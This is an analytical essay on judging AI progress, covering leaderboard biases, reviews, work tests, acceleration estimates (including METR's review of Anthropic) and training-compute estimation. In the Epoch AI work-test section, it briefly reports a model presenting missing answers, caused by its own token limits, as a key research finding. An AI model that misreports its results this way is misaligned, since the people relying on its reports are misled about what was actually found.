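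The large companies also received more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A developer could therefore gain a lot on this kind of test without a larger model or more compute.

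The removal of old models matters more for comparisons across years. The site had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. If the site removes a model before visitors begin to ask harder questions, the model's rating is based on the easier ones, and the formula cannot correct for that.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and began the study after suspecting that the site showed its model too rarely. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) thanked the researchers and said it planned improvements, but disputed some of the figures. It put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and said the study had claimed 8.8 percent. Most of that disagreement is about definitions. The study counted models with fully open code and data separately from those with only open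 weights, and its two shares add up to 38.6 percent.

The reply on data shares does not answer the objection to private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in its version for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, still reports 27 private versions and still concludes that selective publication biases the scores. An Arena rating is still reasonable evidence that people prefer one model's answers to another's. But a small lead is weak evidence, and a change over several years is even weaker, unless the operators publish every version tested and keep some old models in the comparisons.

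### Reviews at release

A reviewer can spend days with a model on work that no vote or benchmark covers. In *Vibe Check*, Parrott and Shipper (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more powerful than Fable 5 and could run for days on coding problems. They also found it faster and friendlier than Fable 5, which they had considered slow and hard to understand. Fable 5.1 also scores higher on the ECI, at 166 compared with 162.5 for Fable 5, but the ECI does not measure how easy a model is to work with.

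The two kinds of evidence agree less closely for Claude Fable 5.2, which set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026. That was about five points above Claude Opus 5.5 and, according to Bogaart and colleagues, higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted. Mollick, who had used the model before its launch, called it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). But Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), judged that it would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for hard, complex or long tasks.

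These judgments are compatible with each other and with the index. If Opus 5.5 already handles someone's everyday requests well, a stronger model has no room to do better on them, just as it has none on a saturated benchmark. A report that a new model "feels the same" is therefore informative only if the person tried it on something the old one couldn't do.

Reviewers also know which model they are using, which can bias their judgment. In AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a user who had praised Fable admitted to a good deal of confirmation bias after the model failed a question that Google's Gemini got right. Reviewers usually try each task only once or twice, too. OpenAI's Sol answered the same question correctly on some attempts but not on others, so a reviewer who asked it once could have judged it either way.

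GPT-6.2 Astra had a mixed reception in November 2026. Willison noted that it scored slightly below Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks and that some users found how it communicated confusing. Theo Browne, a developer who tested it before release, praised how it handled subagents, the helper agents it gives parts of a job to. But when Browne asked it to build a new level for the game Outer Wilds, it stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named video files one of its subagents was writing to.

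Tests with fixed tasks gave a better picture of the same model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 professional fields, but called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, it scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 in an early version of the overall ECI comparison, but 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. Programmers write many of the early reviews, so a model with this profile will probably get less favorable early reviews than its overall score suggests.

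### The November 2025 inflection

Users can also report a much bigger change than benchmarks measure. Willison collects posts about what he calls the November 2025 inflection, when coding agents (models that write, run and correct code by themselves) seemed to become useful almost at once. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, previously a sceptic, called Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released months before.

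Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified changed little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent in September. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2 percent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9 percent and Opus 4.5 80.9 percent. Scores rose more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line, from 42.8 percent for Sonnet 4.5 to 58.1 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The record on the ECI rose from 150.3 in October to 155.1 in December, a clear gain but hardly enough to turn a tool that fails into one that works.

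A small improvement can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes the job 13 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 1.5 points, but users would see the agent go from usually failing to usually succeeding. Willison similarly explains that the models improved incrementally and crossed an "invisible capability line", after which they could handle much harder problems.

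People were also changing how they used the tools. Woolf began with simple programs and moved on to more ambitious ones, so part of the improvement may have come from growing skill and confidence. Willison's first impression of Opus 4.5 was less dramatic than his later view. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, written on the day the model was released, he recalled losing early access mid-project, going back to Sonnet 4.5 and continuing to work at the same pace.

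Reports of the same change from so many experienced programmers are good evidence that something useful happened, but poor evidence of how much the models improved, because the size of the change each programmer felt depended on how difficult their own tasks were relative to what the models could do.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

Users often suspect that a company has secretly replaced a model with a cheaper one. In August 2025, many complained that Claude had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traced the problem to three faults in the systems that serve the model to users.

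One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected during the period. The other faults corrupted the choice of the next token, and some users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

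The pattern of complaints was confusing because the faults overlapped and affected users unevenly. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages in it tended to go there too, so one person could get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The users were right that the service had got worse, and they noticed before the company's tests detected it. But the trained model had not changed, so anyone who concluded from the complaints that Anthropic was serving a model with fewer parameters would have been wrong.

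Users can also complain when nothing has changed, because they get used to a model, give it harder work and remember its early successes. An outsider can check for a real change by sending the same few hundred prompts every day, with the same settings, and scoring the answers the same way. A sudden drop in scores would show that the service had changed, but not whether the cause was a new model, a shorter reasoning budget or a faulty server. Repeated testing also protects benchmark results, since a tester who evaluated Sonnet 4 during the worst hours could have underestimated it.

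### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A controlled test on real work keeps the tasks realistic and removes much of the guesswork, because every model gets the same assignment and the graders apply a fixed standard. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI agents, but they failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for repeating such tests regularly, since benchmarks keep having the same limitations.

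Epoch AI expanded the idea in October. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and received about the same background information as a new employee. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored the models' work against a rubric of requirements that they would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, because the score overstates how much of the job was finished. The models tended to satisfy the easier requirements, and somebody would have to find and repair the rest.

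In a failure especially relevant to measuring models, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style.

In November, Epoch AI ran another round of tests on six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

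A model can lead the ECI and still fail this test, because the index compares models with one another and no score on it corresponds to the level of a competent employee. The index also relies on benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to grade. In October the models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to choose an informative experiment or interpret its result. A model can have a high average over many benchmarks despite a weakness that spoils its work on almost every real assignment.

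The test has only 11 tasks and allows one attempt at each, so a lead of a few points could easily be luck. One organisation's standards also may not match another's. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Dropping it made sense for finding out what models still can't do, but it hides progress. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score, an average of 65 percent over 11 tasks would have become about 68 percent over 12.

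### How much weight this evidence bears

Evidence from use is most valuable for checking what a benchmark gain means. In Epoch AI's October test, two models near the top of the ECI also did best on real work, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which supports the broad ranking. But the rejected work is a strong reason not to read a high index score as the ability to do a job. A controlled test deserves more weight than any number of release reviews. To learn which answer people prefer, a blind vote is better evidence than a reviewer's impression.

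Neither a vote nor a work test can show why a model improved. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests agents on real freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest share of projects that an agent did at least as well as a paid professional rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent, the latter with Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had a stronger scaffold. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes up to 24 hours of computing time per project and a second agent that criticised the work before the first revised it. To separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, the testers would need to run the older models with the new scaffold. Even then, the model's part of the gain could come from scale, better data or better post-training.

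Ordinary releases also combine several possible causes of improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of the models behind the November inflection, came with a higher reasoning setting and had been trained to summarise its own work when its context window filled up. Users who found it better were judging the combined effect of everything that had changed.

Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who, unlike users, can see the models' sizes. Sanders says that model size explains much of the variation in performance, and that larger models are generally more reliable and better at recalling obscure facts. But Sanders also thinks the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra is probably better than Astra at technical communication, so a user who judged mainly by the clarity of a model's explanations could easily mistake the smaller model for the larger one.

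## Judging whether progress has sped up, and why

The programmers who noticed a change in coding agents in November 2025 were describing a few months of their own work. To find out whether progress sped up, an analyst needs the scores of many models over several years, and a test of whether a bent line fits them better than a straight one. Frontier models are few and their scores are uncertain, so the answer can depend on which models the analyst includes. Even a clear bend doesn't identify the cause, since a company can improve its models faster by adding compute more quickly, training differently or doing more research.

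### Fitting one line, then two

The analyst usually starts with the models that set a record when they came out, and plots score against date. A single straight line needs two fitted numbers, a level and a slope. Two separate lines, one on each side of a break, need four, and the date of the break is a fifth if the analyst chose it after seeing the scores. Two lines will almost always pass closer to the points, even if the pace never changed, because the extra numbers can also fit noise. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for them. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

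BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the fitted line, and k is the number of fitted parameters. The fit with the lower BIC is preferred. Statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as negligible and one above 6 as strong evidence.

The ECI records from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are a small real example. The table shows the results of testing them for a break after October 2025, with dates rounded to the month, and of repeating the test with two reasonable changes to the set of models.

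| Models included | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | BIC, one line | BIC, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 records | 9.3 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| The same, plus o1 (December 2024) | 9.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| The same, plus o1, with standard versions in place of OpenAI's Pro models | 11.2 | 16.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The 11 records show a speed-up of 1.8 times, but two lines have only a slightly better BIC than one. Adding one model at the start makes the evidence for a break moderately good. Replacing the Pro models reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times and gives the single line the better BIC. Publishing only one of these rows would overstate how certain the result is.

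Later scores tentatively suggest a faster pace. The steeper line for the 11 records, extended to November 2026, predicts about 170, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Switching to the revised index changes scores too little to explain the difference.

Anthropic runs a similar test on its internal index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company fits a two-piece line and reports the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one.

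### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores left out of the fit, because a curve can fit past data well and still predict badly. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a finite date. The study fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

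They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

On the ECI scores given earlier, models that don't reason at length gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while the record among reasoning models rose by about 13 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months on its original trend, and about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

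The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Epoch AI links the break to the release of reasoning models, the first of which, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. But Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI dated the faster ECI trend from early 2024, before any reasoning model was available. The fitting method may explain the conflict. If the data jump, a fitted line that can bend but can't jump has to steepen beforehand to reach the later points, so the estimated break comes too early.

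WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up. This benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect, so the result is weak evidence that progress on such tasks stayed steady. It is still a reason for caution in generalizing from the other three measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

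Epoch AI has strong evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but weaker evidence on whether the pace changed once or accelerated smoothly, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split into two lines. After a single change, the pace could now stay constant for years, whereas a smooth acceleration would continue.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR evaluators worked inside Anthropic to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied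 free tokens. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR measured the pace on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4.

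Based on this and evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to other work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also thought the ratio might be too high, because models may have overfitted to benchmarks and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

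METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same share would mean that AI had added about a quarter of the original pace.

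Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers speed up. The published version quotes an Anthropic researcher, identified as L, on their favoured explanation of the speed-up, but the public can read only that it was a "non-AI factor" (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

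A reader therefore has to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the evaluators saw one because they expected to. But METR disclosed that one member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

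The exact ratio mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic put the speed-up below two in the public version of a document. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models. The benchmark trend alone could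 not have shown whether the speed-up was above or below two, because its range was 1.1 to 2.9.

### Release dates, unreleased models and tiers

A company can appear to speed up just by releasing its models sooner after finishing them. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 6 points better than the last, for a true pace of 12 points a year. It holds the first model back for six months, the second for four and the third for two, and releases the fourth at once. The public sees a 6-point gain every four months, or 18 points a year. A company that starts to hold its models back for longer will appear to slow down.

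METR dealt with this for unreleased models by using the date when most Anthropic employees could use them. An outsider who could see only the released models would have had good reason to doubt the speed-up. Mowshowitz writes that, with those models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old pace. The newer internal models' scores kept rising too steeply for that explanation, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

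But adding more models does not always add more information. dprkay noticed that two of the internal models on METR's chart had the same dates as public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. dprkay took each pair to be two versions of one pretrained model. If so, an analyst who counts both models in a pair as separate evidence will be too confident in the slope.

Model tiers cause a different problem. Anthropic sells models in several sizes at different prices, and Mythos started a new tier above Opus, previously the largest. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests it was about five times the size. A new top tier raises the frontier even if no tier is improving faster. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model every quarter, and its scores rise by 10 points a year. It then introduces a larger tier that scores 8 points higher and improves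 at the same rate. A line fitted to the last model of the old tier and the first four of the new one rises by about 16 points a year, which would look like a 1.6-fold speed-up.

dprkay redrew METR's chart to allow for this, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models and letting scores jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was still 1.63 times the slope before it, or 1.69 times if the faster pace began ten weeks later. These lines rest on few points, and dprkay read them from a published chart, so the second decimal means nothing. They do suggest that the new tier explains part of METR's 1.9 and leaves a real change of pace.

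### One speed-up at each company

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but other developers' histories suggest a different explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing page of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by splitting the ECI frontier by company. The frontier's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. In nostalgebraist's breakdown, that change came from OpenAI, which sped up with its first reasoning models and overtook its rivals. Anthropic's slope showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic in turn became the frontier.

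On this reading, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the doubling in 2024, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it originally did, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time were too weak. A simpler explanation for Anthropic's speed-up would be that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did.

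METR's figure for all developers fits this account. Its baseline starts in March 2024, so with OpenAI's models included it already covers much of the faster period. The later speed-up should therefore look smaller, and it does, at 1.4 instead of 1.9. METR's other two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's early scores may be too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

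Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this size. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the AECI, against 149 for o3. But Anthropic was relying on such training well before late 2025, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. The ten-point gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet owed very little to pretraining and took eight months, a rate of 15 points a year. dprkay puts the recent AECI slope at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the AECI was also rising by about 15 points a year before the break. Post-training was therefore already producing about as much progress as the old trend required, at least over those eight months. For nostalgebraist to be right, Anthropic must have greatly expanded its reinforcement learning in 2025.

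### METR's case for AI assistance

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. METR itself thinks factors other than AI were probably important in late 2025, when Anthropic's slope changed. The open question is what has kept the pace high since then.

Ruling out a single jump at Mythos does not answer nostalgebraist's proposal, which is a lasting change of slope. Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't quite answer it either. If a company's total compute grows fourfold in a year, as before, while the share it spends on reinforcement learning rises from 2 to 40 percent, its compute for reinforcement learning grows 80-fold. METR saw compute figures for each kind of training and may have been able to exclude this, but the public can't.

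METR's interviews provide some direct evidence that AI assistance contributed to the speed-up. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tries far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold, but METR gave these answers little weight.

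Faster researchers speed up progress by much less than that, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. In the spring of 2026, Todd estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. Those figures fit a rule that the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.4 when compute is fixed. By that rule, researchers would have to become almost six times as productive to double the pace, and a true 12-fold gain in productivity would multiply the pace by 2.7. METR's conclusion would therefore still be plausible if the staff had overstated their gains by a factor of two, but if they had overstated them by a factor of five, AI assistance would explain less than half of a doubling.

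OpenAI is a comparison case, since its researchers use models not much weaker than Anthropic's. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, looked at data OpenAI published in November. Its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900 percent since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 counts this against METR's conclusion, which is fair, but the point is limited because researchers who are short of chips may use AI to choose and design better experiments without running more of them. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in early 2026, and reinforcement learning can't explain that, because it comes after pretraining.

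METR's reading is more plausible for the second half of 2026, and nostalgebraist's is more plausible for late 2025. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old pace only recently, which fits both readings. The next year should make it clearer whether the main cause is reinforcement learning or AI assistance. One commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had already argued that reinforcement learning would speed up progress only until its compute caught up with that of pretraining, and that the lasting effect would be to move the trend forward by less than a year. If that happened at Anthropic, the company's slope should level off or fall. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the models improve, and it should rise at other companies too.

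### What a dated trend leaves out

Scores and dates alone could not have settled any of these arguments. Longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and models trained to reason all arrived within a few months of each other in 2024, so a break in the trend then fits each of them equally well. Matching dates is even less reliable when a cause takes months to have an effect. For example, a better coding agent has to help with an experiment, the experiment has to improve a training run, and the run has to finish before any score changes.

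The same problem affects scaling. In the earlier example of a company whose scores rise by 10.8 points a year, a fourfold annual increase in training compute accounted for 6 of those points. If the company's pace doubled to 21.6 points a year and only compute had changed, compute would have to grow about 48-fold a year. Spending on that scale would be hard to hide, so even a rough outside estimate of compute could rule out such growth.

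Compute can still matter to progress even if it did not cause a speed-up. If the company's compute kept growing fourfold, scaling would still add 6 points a year, but its share of the progress would fall from 56 to 28 percent. It is just as hard to separate the effects of compute and methods in the straight part of a trend, before any break, because the two have advanced together for years.

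## Estimating training compute from hardware, spending and scores

To separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, an analyst first needs to know how much compute was used, which the developers of the strongest models rarely disclose. Epoch AI fills the gaps in its database with three methods. If it has enough information, it counts the operations that training required. Otherwise, it calculates how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the training time, or, if it can't do that either, infers the compute from the model's test scores. For many models, all three methods fail. Ritchie notes that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because researchers could not produce even a rough estimate.

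### Counting the operations

Counting operations is the most reliable method because it depends only on the model's design and the amount of training text, not on how efficiently the chips ran. For many open-weight models, outsiders can estimate the total as six operations per parameter per training token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

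A more careful count adds up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the original Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and whose design underlies today's language models. Running one token forward through the network takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations, and training on that token takes three times as many. The researchers trained the network for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so training took about 3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹) = 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

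The short rule, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 37 percent too high. About 62 million of the parameters are in tables where the model looks up a token's values without multiplying anything. Without them the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, very close to the full count. The rule is more accurate for large models because these tables are a much smaller part of them. With very long inputs its estimate is too low, because it leaves out the extra operations needed to compare each token with all the others.

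Sources also differ in what they count as an operation. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two. Comparing figures that use different conventions without converting them introduces a factor-of-two error.

None of this helps with a closed model whose developer withholds both the parameters and the tokens.

### Multiplying chips by time

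The second method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is 30 to 50 percent for most large runs.

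OpenAI, for example, said that training its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, which uses 16 binary digits for each value. Epoch AI had to assume that the training used this format and that the chips averaged 30 percent of their maximum speed, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

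The same calculation works for a large modern run. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit, for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how the answer changes if the outsider is wrong about the length of the run, the utilisation or the number format, since an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

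| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 90 days, 40%, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days instead of 90 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days instead of 90 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% utilisation instead of 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% utilisation instead of 40% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 days, 30%, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days, 50%, 8-bit | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |

The highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest, but either extreme would require several assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. The number format matters most. If the company revealed that it used 16-bit arithmetic, the top of the range would fall to 5.1 × 10²⁶.

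The usual range for utilisation may be too narrow. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study of OpenAI and two Chinese companies, assumed only 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At 15 percent, the hypothetical run would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The example also understates the uncertainty by taking the number and type of chips as given, because outsiders often have to guess those too.

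### Three classes of confidence

Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes according to how much it had to assume. The table shows the 90 percent interval for each class, applied to an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Class | Factor in either direction | Range for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ | Everything disclosed, or only the utilisation missing |
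| Likely | 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Chips and time disclosed, number format unclear |
| Speculative | 31 | 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ | Chips and time both guessed |

Missing details can move an estimate out of the top class, as happened with MedBERT, a small medical model. Its developers reported training it for a week on a single V100, but not which number format they used or whether they enabled the chip's faster arithmetic circuits. Those details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

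The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is classed as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports that give only a rough idea of the hardware and the length of the run. An error in either would directly affect the estimate.

A factor of 31 probably overstates the doubt about GPT-4's compute. The bottom of the range is only about twice GPT-3's compute, which is hard to believe for a model so much stronger. In a separate search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI treated GPT-4 as already known to exceed that level. The class also reflects the least certain of a model's recorded values for parameters, dataset size and compute, so it is best read as a warning about the quality of the evidence. An analyst who needs an interval for one model should build it from the inputs, as in the invented case.

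### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When the hardware is also unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are available. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the closed model's score. It checks the results by leaving out some of the scores and, where it can, also considers how much computing power the developer had.

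Suppose models with disclosed compute score 50 percent at 10²⁴ FLOP, 73 percent at 10²⁵ and 88 percent at 10²⁶. A closed model that scores 82 percent falls about halfway between the last two, at roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if its developer's methods were three times as efficient as those behind the other models, its actual training compute would be about 10²⁵ FLOP. The curve therefore estimates effective compute, which is the compute needed to reach the same score with the methods used for the disclosed models.

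Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This only partly solves the problem, because nobody outside a closed company knows how efficient its methods are. Post-training makes the error larger. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, so this method would give a far higher compute estimate for GPT-5, although GPT-5 very likely used less.

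The method is still useful for rough screening. To find models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, and then examined them more closely. Some false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the main aim is to avoid missing large models.

Compute estimates derived from scores are useless for studying how scores depend on compute. Suppose an analyst has ten models with disclosed compute, and their scores rise by about 10 points for each tenfold increase, with plenty of scatter. The analyst fits a line to them, uses it to estimate the compute of 40 closed models from their scores, and plots all 50 together. The 40 new points lie exactly on the line because their compute was calculated from it. The relationship now looks almost perfect, but the original ten models are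 still the only evidence for it.

The circularity also hides improvements in training methods. If a company reached the score of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate would still be 10²⁶, and scaling would seem to explain the whole gain. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that researchers can filter them out.

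### Chips, buildings and electricity

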